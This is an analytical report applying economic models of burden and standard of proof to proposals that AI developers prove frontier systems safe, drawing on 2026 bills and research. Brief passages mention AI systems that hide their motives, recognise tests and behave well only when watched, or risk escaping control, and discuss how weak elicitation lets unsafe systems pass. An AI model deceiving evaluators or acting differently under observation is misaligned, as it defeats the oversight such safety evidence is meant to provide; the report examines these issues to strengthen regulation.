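# Predicted incentive effects of requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe

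## What does it mean to require proof of safety?

In some industries, including nuclear power and much of aviation, a company may not start up a plant or sell a product until it has shown that the risks are low enough. Some AI policy researchers want the same rule for the most capable AI systems, under which a developer could not release a system before showing that its risks are below a set level. In autumn 2026, legislators in Washington and London took up weaker and stronger versions of the idea.

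Requiring proof of safety would screen out some dangerous systems. It would also change which tests developers run, whether they spend money on making a system safer or on making it look safer, and whether they submit a system for review at all. Economists have long studied how people behave when they must prove something to get what they want, and their models can be used to predict how AI developers would respond.

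### Burden, standard and default

Any requirement for proof involves three decisions. The *burden of proof* determines who must produce evidence, and who loses if none appears. The *standard of proof* is how sure the verifier must be to decide in favour of the party with the burden. The verifier is whoever judges the evidence and allows or blocks release, such as a regulator, a court or an appointed assessor. The *default* determines whether the system is released if nobody produces any evidence.

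A legislature can change the burden of proof, the standard of proof or the default without changing the others. In ordinary courts, prosecutors and civil claimants both carry the burden and lose if they present no evidence. But a prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while a claimant usually only has to show that its version is more likely than not. Laws separate the burden from the default less often, but they can. Suppose a statute required developers to hand over their test results and fined them if they didn't, but let the system stay on sale. The developer would carry the burden of producing evidence, but the default would still be release.

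In public debate, people tend to treat the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the default as a single issue. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, criticizes responsible scaling policies, the voluntary commitments under which AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities as the models grow, because they presume a system safe until auditors have clear evidence that it is already dangerous. He is objecting to the burden (auditors must find the evidence), the standard (the evidence must be clear) and the default (development continues in the meantime). A reformer could change any one of these without the others, for instance by leaving the testing to auditors but halting development until they have finished. Miotti wants to move the burden to the companies, as in other high-risk sectors.

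### Affirmative safety and the safety case

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail what companies would have to show. A regulator names the categories of risk that matter and sets an acceptable level for each. The developer must then make a positive case that its activities keep the risk below that level. Failing to find clear signs of danger is not enough. The approach comes from older industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, want evidence that a reactor design has an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

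For AI, the authors suggest a threshold of 1 in 100,000 both for major harm from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control. They suggest 1 in 10,000 for a major threat to democratic institutions from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are only illustrations, and they lack a time period, so a regulator would still have to decide whether 1 in 100,000 applies to a year, a model or a release. Even so, they offer more than NIST, the US standards agency, whose voluntary framework for AI risk leaves users to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

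A risk threshold, which sets how dangerous a system may be, is easily confused with a standard of proof, which sets how confident the verifier must be that the system meets the threshold. Suppose that failures were independent events that a test could count, under conditions that matched real use. About 300,000 trials without a failure would then justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, while 99% confidence would take about 460,000. The stricter standard therefore requires roughly half as much testing again for the same threshold. Wasil and colleagues give numbers for the threshold but do not specify the standard.

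Nobody can count catastrophes in this way, so a developer would need evidence of other kinds as well. The authors describe four:

- *Behavioural evidence* comes from the system's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps to train a system by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or has only learned to give answers that the novice would take for correct.
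- *Cognitive evidence* comes from the system's internals. It matters because a system might hide its motives, or recognise a test and behave well for the occasion (evaluation awareness). The authors propose taking models that give identical outputs on chosen inputs, although some of them follow instructions only while someone is watching, and seeing whether the developer's tools can tell which are which.
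- *Developmental evidence* concerns how the developer designed and trained the system. At its strongest it would consist of mathematical guarantees about what the system can do.
- *Operational evidence* concerns the company: how well it protects the model from theft, how its staff treat safety concerns, and how quickly it could respond to an emergency.

Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems (the most capable at the time), and of no case where research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. Such gaps are one reason critics object that the rule would amount to a ban.

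A developer would normally present its evidence in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI system, the objective is to avoid unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This definition specifies a period and an event, which a probability threshold alone does not. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside specialists who attack the system to find weaknesses, and forecasts of how much more capable it might become after release. The scope states the conditions under which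 the case holds, such as who has access to the system and how far users may improve it before the developer has to write a new case.

To make a safety case, a developer must report its test results and explain why they mean that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues have the reader assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them that it is safe enough, but this convention for reading the document doesn't bind anyone. If a company writes a safety case for its own board, with no law requiring it, no outside verifier can hold back the release. Critics in older industries say that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

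### Where current laws and bills put the burden

American state law has so far mainly required developers to disclose information. California's first attempt to regulate the largest models, SB 1047, would have set up a framework to prevent catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, and the state then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), based on the group's report. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". California is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that those choices will have effects well beyond the state.

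*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus across laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere that developers should publish and follow a document describing how they manage severe risks. In Congress, the Great American AI Act would add regular checks by independent companies on whether developers' precautions are adequate, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Disclosure rules of this sort require a developer to say what it does about risk, but not to prove a particular system safe before releasing it to the public.

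Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 go further, and they place the burden differently.

**The government must show danger.** In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The developer could release the model unless the department showed a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

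Independent evaluators would give the department some of the evidence and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Critics said a dangerous model would be harder to stop under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the draft bill reflects its Advanced AI Framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic used that framework to ask for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous models and for fines tied to global revenue. By 20 October the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft, but the wording it called imprecise concerns which state laws the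 bill would override, not who must prove what. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a set of principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

**The developer must show reasonable precautions on request.** US Senate negotiators were considering this version in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relies on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, developers would owe a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable precautions against harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were doing so. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A developer whose model was blocked would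 have to go to court to release it, whereas in Anthropic's draft the government has to go to court to stop a release.

Proof that a developer took reasonable steps is also different from proof of affirmative safety, because a careful company can still end up with a dangerous system. If the secretary never asks for proof, the developer doesn't have to provide any, so release remains the default. As of 14 September, the negotiators (Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar) had published no text. They were still discussing how much power the government would hold, and who would run the safety tests was also in dispute.

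**The developer must supply evidence before release.** The clearest official move toward this requirement is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. One gap is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". To close it, someone must produce the evidence while the system is still in the laboratory, almost certainly the developer or an assessor whom the developer lets in.

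Two more of the ten gaps concern the same rule. The UK has not defined acceptable harm, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the Government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Wasil and colleagues proposed this division of labour, in which the public authority sets the acceptable level of risk and the developer shows that it meets that level.

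Developers in Britain can currently release AI systems without first proving them safe. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Byrne chairs a select committee, which can only recommend legislation, and told Burnham that the principles echo the committee's report. For verification, Burnham had in mind independent experts who would check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories. None of the four principles would by itself require developers to have evidence of safety before a release.

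### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes such rules easier to compare. Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.6, where "safe" means its risks are below the regulator's limit. Society gains 1 if a safe system is released and loses 9 if an unsafe one is released. If the verifier blocks the system, society neither gains nor loses, whether or not the system is safe.

| | System is safe (probability 0.6) | System is unsafe (probability 0.4) |
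|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −9 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

If everything is released untested, the average result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. A verifier that blocks everything does better, with a result of 0. If the verifier could tell exactly which systems are safe and released only those, it would average 0.6. No rule about evidence can do better as long as the systems themselves stay the same.

The verifier should allow a release only if it is more than 90% sure that the system is safe. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, given all the evidence so far. A safe release gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 9, so the expected value of a release is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. More generally, if a safe release gains *G* and an unsafe one loses *L*, the threshold is *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss were 99 instead of 9, the threshold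 would be 99%.

The same arithmetic confirms that standard, default and burden are separate choices. The 90% standard depends only on the gain and the loss, while the best default also depends on what share of systems are safe to begin with. If 60% are safe, the verifier should block a system it has learned nothing about. If 95% were safe, releasing systems untested would bring an average gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the default should be release, although the standard would still be 90%. The table does not determine who should produce the evidence that could raise the verifier's confidence from 60% to 90%. That depends on what the evidence would cost each side, and the usual argument for putting the burden on developers is that they can get it more cheaply.

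Developers choose what to test and what to submit, and they want to release their systems, which the example leaves out. Researchers built most models of this behaviour for courts, drug approval and statistical testing, so most of the predictions below apply a general model to AI, and only a few come from published work on AI. The models point to three risks: developers may choose tests that unsafe systems pass nearly as often as safe ones, inflate the evidence to make a system look safer than it is, or hold back systems that would have done good. How serious each risk is depends heavily on how well the verifier can interpret the evidence.

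## Does cheaper access to evidence justify putting the burden on developers?

Unlike an outsider, a developer starts with its system's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the system behaves), the training records, and the staff who trained it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals to shift the burden of proof, including safety cases and markets in which developers would have to buy compliance services. These proposals share the premise that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and so should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance.

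Cheaper access to evidence doesn't by itself justify putting the burden on developers. Economists who modelled which party in a civil lawsuit should produce evidence found that cheap access is only one of several things that matter. The predictions about AI in this section come from applying their models of lawsuits to a new case.

### Who presents evidence, and when

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) models a lawsuit in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of negligence. The court can't search for evidence itself. Both parties have access to the same evidence, which is enough to settle whether the defendant was negligent, and both know what it shows. The court sees either all of it or none of it. Presenting the evidence costs little enough that a party will always do so if winning requires it.

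For AI, the disputed question is whether a system is unsafe, with the developer as the defendant and the verifier as the plaintiff. This comparison fits Anthropic's draft bill most closely because the bill separates the Commerce Department from the court that decides, whereas a licensing regulator would be both opponent and judge.

Suppose the developer has the burden of proof, so the system stays off the market if nobody presents evidence. The developer will present favourable evidence because it can't release the system otherwise, and will withhold unfavourable evidence because presenting it would cost money and change nothing. The verifier then has no reason to present evidence. If the evidence shows safety, the developer will present it, and if it shows danger, the system stays off the market anyway.

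If the verifier has the burden instead, the system is released when neither side presents evidence. The developer therefore never presents the evidence, because favourable evidence is unnecessary and unfavourable evidence would hurt its case. The verifier presents the evidence only if it shows danger.

| | Evidence shows the system is safe | Evidence shows the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has the burden | Developer presents it; release | Nobody presents it; no release |
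| Verifier has the burden | Nobody presents it; release | Verifier presents it; no release |

Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, illustrates the same reasoning with an example in which 10 units are at stake and presenting evidence costs 2. A defendant who has the burden loses 10 if he stays silent. If he presents evidence, he loses only 2 if he was blameless but 12 if he was at fault, so only the blameless defendant presents it.

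In both rows of the table, safe systems reach the market and unsafe ones don't. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, the burden of proof affects only who pays for evidence and how often.

### The cheaper assignment

If the decisions are the same either way, the only thing left to minimise is the cost of presenting evidence. Call the developer's cost *D* and the verifier's cost *V*. A developer with the burden pays *D* only when the system is safe, so the expected cost is P(safe) × *D*. A verifier with the burden pays *V* only when the system is unsafe, so the expected cost is P(unsafe) × *V*. The developer should therefore bear the burden if

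P(unsafe) × *V* > P(safe) × *D*.

In the running example, where 40% of systems are unsafe, the condition becomes 0.4 × *V* > 0.6 × *D*, so the verifier's cost must be more than 1.5 times the developer's. If the evidence would cost the developer $10 million and the verifier $20 million, putting the burden on the developer costs $6 million on average and putting it on the verifier costs $8 million, so the developer should bear it.

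If only 10% of systems were unsafe, the verifier's cost would have to be more than 9 times the developer's to justify putting the burden on the developer. With the same costs of $10 million for the developer and $20 million for the verifier, the burden would cost $9 million on average if the developer had it and $2 million if the verifier did. The verifier should therefore have the burden, even though the developer could produce the evidence for half the price.

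Giving the burden of proof to the side that is probably wrong saves money, because that side will usually stay silent, which costs nothing. When nearly all systems are safe, a rule that makes developers prove safety requires nearly all of them to pay for evidence, while a verifier that only had to prove danger would rarely pay for any. Developers' cheaper access to evidence is therefore not enough to justify putting the burden on them. A legislator would also need to know roughly what share of systems are unsafe, and nobody has a reliable figure for the most capable AI systems.

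A verifier may learn something about a particular system before it assigns the burden. Hay and Spier give the example of a surgical implement left inside a patient. Careful surgeons almost never do this, so courts make the surgeon prove that he took care. Hay and Spier also work through a case in which 10% of people break the rule and the plaintiff's evidence costs 1.5 times as much as the defendant's. In that case, the plaintiff should keep the burden unless the court has seen a sign at least six times as likely to come from a rule-breaker as from someone who complied.

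The same numbers fit AI. If 10% of systems are unsafe, a warning sign six times as common among unsafe systems as among safe ones raises the probability that a system is unsafe to 40%, as in the running example. At that probability, the break-even cost ratio is 1.5. This supports shifting the burden to the developer after a trigger, such as an early test that finds a dangerous capability, more than it supports placing the burden on every developer for every system.

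Gómez warns against shifting the burden of proof just because an activity is dangerous. Accidents happen in very dangerous activities even when people take care, so an accident is weak evidence of fault. He accepts that a large difference in the cost of getting evidence can justify shifting the burden, but he sees no reason to expect such differences to be common in dangerous activities. His warning applies to the Senate negotiators' version, which is about developers' precautions. It is weaker against affirmative safety, because a system's dangerous capabilities are direct evidence of its risk, however careful its developer was.

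### What developers can show more cheaply

The developer's advantage differs between the four kinds of evidence that Wasil and colleagues describe. It is smallest for behavioural evidence, because anyone with access to a system can give it tasks and record its answers. However, an outsider usually needs the developer's help to test a version with its safeguards switched off. Cognitive evidence requires access to the model's weights. Developmental evidence depends on training records and staff who remember which training runs went wrong and what they did about it. Operational evidence is in security logs, incident reports and the experience of employees.

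Courts already put the burden of proof on one side in some disputes where the evidence exists and that side holds it. Hay and Spier point out that in disputes over unpaid income tax, the American tax court puts the burden on taxpayers, who know their own finances better than the tax authority does. Similarly, someone looking after another person's goods has to explain any damage to them.

A developer's access to its system helps much less when the evidence doesn't exist. Even with the weights, a developer can't tell whether its system is hiding its motives unless somebody has a reliable way to read motives from weights. Both the developer and the verifier would have to do the missing research first, perhaps without success. If neither can produce the evidence, however much it spends, comparing their costs is pointless. The outcome then depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof, and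 no system could pass if the developer bears it.

The verifier may even have the advantage on some questions. A government can have classified knowledge of how weapons are made that a developer's staff lack, and this would help it judge whether a system's answers would be useful for building one.

### Where AI departs from the assumptions

The argument from cheaper access assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows, but an AI verifier usually doesn't. At the end of their article, Hay and Spier briefly compare a party that has the burden with a court that investigates for itself. The party knows what the evidence shows and pays to present it only when it is favourable, while the court has to gather it in every case to find out. They make the comparison for a plaintiff, but it also applies to a developer. Putting the burden on the developer is cheaper if P(safe) × *D* is less than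 *V*, where *D* is the developer's cost of presenting the evidence and *V* is the verifier's cost of gathering it.

In the running example, this lowers the break-even ratio from 1.5 to 0.6, so the developer should do the work even if a verifier could do it for 30% less. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the ratio falls from 9 to 0.9.

The developer may also have only a guess about what an expensive test will show, and it pays for the test whatever the result. If neither side knows the result in advance, whichever side has to test would pay its full testing cost for every system, so the side with the lower cost should run the tests.

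| Who knows what the evidence shows | Break-even *V*/*D* if 40% of systems are unsafe | Break-even *V*/*D* if 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1.5 | 9 |
| Only the developer | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Neither side | 1 | 1 |

The first row's assumption is the least realistic for AI, and it is the only one under which a developer with a clear cost advantage might avoid the burden. Because that assumption fails, the case for putting the burden on developers is considerably stronger, most of all when unsafe systems are rare.

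The case for putting the burden on developers assumes that presenting evidence is cheap relative to the stakes. In *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay drops this assumption for parties who are unsure of their case. A party with the burden then presents evidence only if its estimated chance of success, multiplied by what it stands to gain, is more than the evidence costs. A developer that is 60% confident in a system and expects $500 million from releasing it would pay up to $300 million for the evidence. Running existing tests would probably cost far less. But a university group that earns nothing from a release might refuse to pay even a modest sum, and a company might abandon a system if the proof required years of new research. Some safe systems would then stay off the market, which weakens the case for the burden.

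An agency with a fixed budget and dozens of systems to examine may also give up on a doubtful case. If the agency has the burden of proof, an unsafe system could then go on sale. Which side should have the burden depends partly on which of these two failures does more harm.

**Hay and Spier leave out the harm from wrong decisions.** They minimise only the cost of presenting evidence, which makes sense in their model because everyone with a good case presents it. Hay adds the expected harm from errors, which is the probability that the party with the burden is right, times the probability that it still presents no evidence, times the harm from the wrong decision.

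Using the gains and losses of the running example, assume that each side fails to present a good case one time in five. The expected loss from errors is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 if the developer has the burden and 0.4 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.72, six times as much, if the verifier has it. If only 10% of systems were unsafe, the two would be equal at 0.18. But if an unsafe release also caused a loss of 99 instead of 9, the expected loss would be 1.98 with the burden on the verifier and still 0.18 with the burden on the developer.

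Hay lists four reasons a court might put the burden of proof on the defendant: the plaintiff is probably right, the plaintiff's evidence costs more, the plaintiff has more at stake, or wrongly ruling for the defendant does more harm than wrongly ruling for the plaintiff. Cheaper access to evidence is only the second of these, and for catastrophic risks the fourth is a stronger argument because it applies even when the developer has no cost advantage.

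Hay also sees a danger in putting the burden of proof on the defendant. A plaintiff who has nothing to prove can start even a baseless dispute at almost no cost and collect a settlement from a defendant who wants to avoid the expense of defending himself. The nearest equivalent in AI is the commerce secretary's power, in the Senate negotiators' version, to request proof. Because a request would cost the department little but could be expensive for a developer to answer, an official could make or threaten one to get concessions on something else.

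Hay and Spier assume that the court sees all the evidence or none of it, reasoning that if one party presents the evidence selectively, the other will supply the rest. An AI verifier can't supply results it has never seen, so a developer could run ten tests and submit only the best three. Cheap access to evidence would make this easier by giving the developer more results to choose from.

The verifier would have to pay to check for omissions. Hay leaves the court's own costs out of his model for simplicity, though he notes that they would be easy to add. In the earlier example, the developer can produce evidence for $10 million and the verifier could investigate for $20 million. If checking the developer's file properly also costs $20 million, each submission costs $30 million in total. If 60% of systems are safe and only their developers submit files, putting the burden on developers costs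 an average of 0.6 × $30 million = $18 million per system, slightly less than an investigation. If 90% are safe, the average is $27 million. If developers of unsafe systems also submit files, with the bad results left out, the cost is $30 million for every system and the developer's advantage is gone. Of the four assumptions, this one would weaken the argument from cheap access most if it failed.

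### Models with a better-informed defendant

Later economists asked what a court should do when one party probably knows more and might be hiding evidence. In Demougin and Fluet (2007), *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, both parties have a basic file of evidence, and each may also have a second file. If a party doesn't produce a second file, the court can't tell whether the party is withholding it or never had one. Demougin and Fluet find that the rule that best deters careless behaviour tends to put the burden on the party more likely to have the second file, after taking account of what the basic file suggests.

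In one of their examples, the basic file is 0.9 times as likely to arise from carelessness as from care, which slightly favours the defendant. The defendant has an 80% chance of having the second file, and the plaintiff has a 60% chance. If neither side produces it, the ratio rises to about 1.2, because a careful defendant would probably have had favourable evidence to show. The defendant should therefore lose unless he produces the file. If the two chances are swapped, the ratio falls to about 0.65 and the plaintiff should have to produce it.

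A company that has trained one of the most capable systems almost certainly has test results that it hasn't published. If the public evidence about the system is mixed and the company offers nothing more, a verifier has reason to suspect that the unpublished results are bad. This supports putting the burden on developers even where gathering evidence costs them no less than it costs the verifier. But the verifier has to know which tests developers normally run, or it won't notice that a result is missing.

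Demougin and Fluet also find that expectations about silence can be self-fulfilling. If courts infer nothing from missing evidence, a defendant with good evidence has no reason to pay to present it, so its absence means very little. If courts assume the worst, defendants with good evidence present it, and silence becomes a bad sign. Both patterns can be stable under the same standard of proof, and a legal rule on the burden of proof is one way to move everyone to the second, which is better. For AI, the equivalent of the first pattern is a voluntary regime in which nobody expects developers to publish a full set of results. A careful developer gains little by publishing them, and outsiders can't tell it apart from a careless one.

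In the previous model, a party can hide evidence but can't fabricate it. Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, allow for contrived evidence. Their defendant privately knows how much effort he made, and one who made little effort pays more for each piece of evidence in his favour, because he has to search harder, coach witnesses or pay bribes. Careful defendants therefore present more evidence than careless ones, and the court can partly infer from the amount which kind it is facing. As the court's presumption against defendants grows stronger, careless defendants are the first to stop defending themselves. If it grows stronger still, careful ones stop too.

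For AI, this result depends on whether making an unsafe system look safe costs more than showing that a safe system is safe. It does cost more when the test is hard for an unsafe system to pass. But if developers can cheaply train almost any system to pass, those with unsafe systems will submit as much evidence as those with safe ones, and the burden of proof won't distinguish between them.

*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) presents a related model of the trade-off between the cost of lawsuits and the losses from careless behaviour. A strong presumption in the defendant's favour ends lawsuits but encourages carelessness, and a strong presumption in the plaintiff's favour has the opposite effects. The best presumption depends on whether lawsuits or carelessness would do more damage, so a defendant's private knowledge doesn't automatically justify the heaviest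 burden.

### Could the verifier get access instead?

A critic could accept that developers have these advantages and propose a law to remove them. The law could give the verifier the weights, the logs and the right to question staff, while leaving the verifier responsible for finding danger.

Courts have something similar in discovery, the rules that let each party demand the other's evidence. Hay and Spier reply that discovery has its own costs. If only the defendant knows which files are useful, the plaintiff can't trust him when he says a file contains nothing, so she searches it even if he is telling the truth. Hay adds that a party may be able to hide the critical document among many others. A verifier with full access to an AI developer's records would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the developer's own staff are the ones who know which of thousands of training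 runs mattered.

Access would lower the verifier's cost. In the running example, investigation would become the cheaper choice only if that cost fell below 60% of the developer's, or below 90% if only a tenth of systems were unsafe. A reduction that large seems unlikely for evidence about how one company trained one system. It is more plausible for standard behavioural tests, because a specialist assessor can design a set of biological-weapons tests once and use it on every developer's systems, while each developer working alone would have to design its own.

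Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, raises a stronger objection to relying on the investigator. He finds that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposing parties than by investigating for himself, even if an investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn something even from an inconclusive contest. Shin links this to increasing returns in the working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures* (1997), where each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, which isn't true of the investigator's information.

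His result applies only partly to AI, because he assumes two parties with opposite interests. A developer has a strong interest in releasing its system, but often nobody with comparable resources has an interest in stopping the release. Without an opponent to present the unfavourable results, the verifier hears only the developer's case.

The best argument for access is that it makes the evidence more complete, even if the evidence is no cheaper. A verifier that can open the developer's records can look for the seven tests that the developer left out, and can run tests of its own.

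Giving a verifier access to the evidence also doesn't require taking the burden of proof off the developer. Demougin and Fluet describe an active judge, as in German civil courts, who tells the parties during the case how he will rule if he hears nothing more. In their model, this produces the best assignment of the burden without a fixed rule, because the judge can adapt the assignment to the evidence so far. An AI verifier could similarly inspect the records, tell the developer that they don't yet justify release, and name the missing results. The developer would still have to produce those results, at its own lower cost, and would lose if it didn't. Assessors embedded in the laboratories would be well placed to do this, provided they can tell which results are missing.

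## Which safety tests would developers choose?

A developer that must prove its system safe usually picks the tests, sets how hard the testers try, and proposes what counts as a pass. A test is *informative* if safe systems pass it much more often than unsafe ones. Its *false-pass rate* is the probability that an unsafe system passes. The verifier wants this rate to be as low as possible, but a developer that cares only about releasing its system would choose tests with a higher rate, even if it reported every result honestly.

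### A developer designs its own test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a person who designs a test to influence somebody else's decision. The decision-maker sees both the design and the result. Neither person knows the truth in advance, both start from the same estimate of it, and the designer can't hide or alter the result.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but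 she still convicts because each incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

A developer seeking release is in much the same position as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, which is not about AI. In this report's running example, 60% of systems are safe. Releasing a safe system gains 1 and releasing an unsafe one loses 9, so the verifier needs to be 90% sure a system is safe before allowing its release.

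Suppose first that release is the default. The developer can release its system without any evidence, so a test can't improve its chances of release, and a bad result might lead the verifier to step in. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer gains nothing from testing if it wouldn't want to share any result. The developer therefore doesn't test, and the average outcome for society is −3.

If blocking is the default, the developer needs a test that can raise the verifier's confidence from 60% to 90%. It wants every safe system to pass. It also wants as many unsafe systems as possible to pass, but each one makes a pass less convincing. If *q* is the false-pass rate, the probability that a system is safe after passing is

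0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*).

The developer raises *q*, the chance that an unsafe system passes the test, until the probability that a passing system is safe falls to exactly 0.9, at *q* = 1/6. Out of 300 systems, all 180 safe ones pass, and so do 20 of the 120 unsafe ones. The verifier releases these 200 systems, two thirds of the total, each with a 90% chance of being safe.

Releasing the 180 safe systems gains 180, and releasing the 20 unsafe ones loses 20 × 9 = 180, so the average result is 0. That is better than −3, but the improvement comes entirely from the default, since a verifier that blocked every system without looking at evidence would also get 0. A fully informative test would average 0.6, but the developer won't choose it because it would allow only 180 releases instead of 200.

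The test gives the verifier information, because a system that fails is certainly unsafe and one that passes is more likely to be safe than an untested one. But the developer has made a pass just convincing enough to get the system released, so the verifier is no better off releasing it than withholding it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern holds well beyond their example. Under the designer's best test, a decision-maker who gives the answer the designer likes least is certain that it is right, while one who gives an answer the designer prefers is generally indifferent between that answer and another.

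### A higher standard makes developers choose better tests

The verifier can do better by demanding more than 90% confidence. If it commits to 98%, the developer has to lower the false-pass rate to about 3%, and the average result rises to about 0.49.

| Standard the verifier commits to | False-pass rate the developer chooses | Share of systems released | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
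| 90% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 95% | 7.9% | 63.2% | 0.32 |
| 98% | 3.1% | 61.2% | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1.5% | 60.6% | 0.55 |
| Certainty | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |

Raising the standard from 90% to 98% lowers the developer's chance of release only slightly, from 67% to 61%, and all of the additional systems it blocks are unsafe. This assumes that a test with a low enough false-pass rate exists. If it doesn't, the higher standard would block safe systems too.

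The verifier has to commit to the standard before the developer designs the test. Suppose it announces that it must be 98% sure a system is safe, and the developer's test leaves it 95% sure. Releasing the system is worth 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.5 on average, and blocking it is worth 0. A verifier that decides case by case would be tempted to release it, and developers who expected this would go back to designing tests for 90%. A statute could remove the temptation by fixing the standard, although the verifier would then sometimes have to block a system that looked worth releasing.

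When most systems are safe, the standard also determines whether developers test at all. A requirement for proof has no effect unless its standard is higher than the verifier's confidence before testing. If 95% of systems are safe, a verifier that needs only 90% confidence already has it, so the developer could use a test that every system passes. The average result would then be 0.5, the same as with no testing. A standard of 98% would force the developer to use a test that only 39% of unsafe systems pass, and would raise the average to 0.78.

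No real developer could set a false-pass rate this precisely, so the figures are limits. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer in their model does at least as well as it would under any other way of communicating the same information. If the verifier reasons correctly and insists on 90%, developers could get at most two thirds of systems released, though a verifier that misreads a test's design could release more.

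The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about release. Suppose instead that it earns 1 from any release but expects to pay a penalty if the system turns out to be unsafe. In this simple version, a penalty of less than 1 doesn't change the developer's choice of test, because releasing an unsafe system is still profitable. If the penalty is more than 1, the developer wants to catch every unsafe system and chooses the fully informative test.

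Developers might also use AI to decide which evidence to present. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to change another model's opinion on debating topics by choosing what to tell it. Stronger models were more persuasive, and training could make small models about as persuasive as large ones. The model being persuaded was small and the topics were unrelated to safety tests, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether an AI system could sway a regulator.

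### How hard the testers try

A developer can easily get a test that every safe system passes and some unsafe ones pass too, by having its testers search less than thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Safe systems will pass any such search because they have no dangerous abilities to find, and an unsafe system will pass only if the testers miss the ones it has.

*Elicitation* means drawing out what a system can do. Testers may train it further on the task, give it tools, or use a version without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for a developer that wants to argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, meaning specialists who think like attackers, lists the ways people or the system itself could cause one, then designs "proxy tasks" that are easier or safer to test than the catastrophe itself. If the system can't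 do the proxy tasks, it shouldn't be able to cause the catastrophe either.

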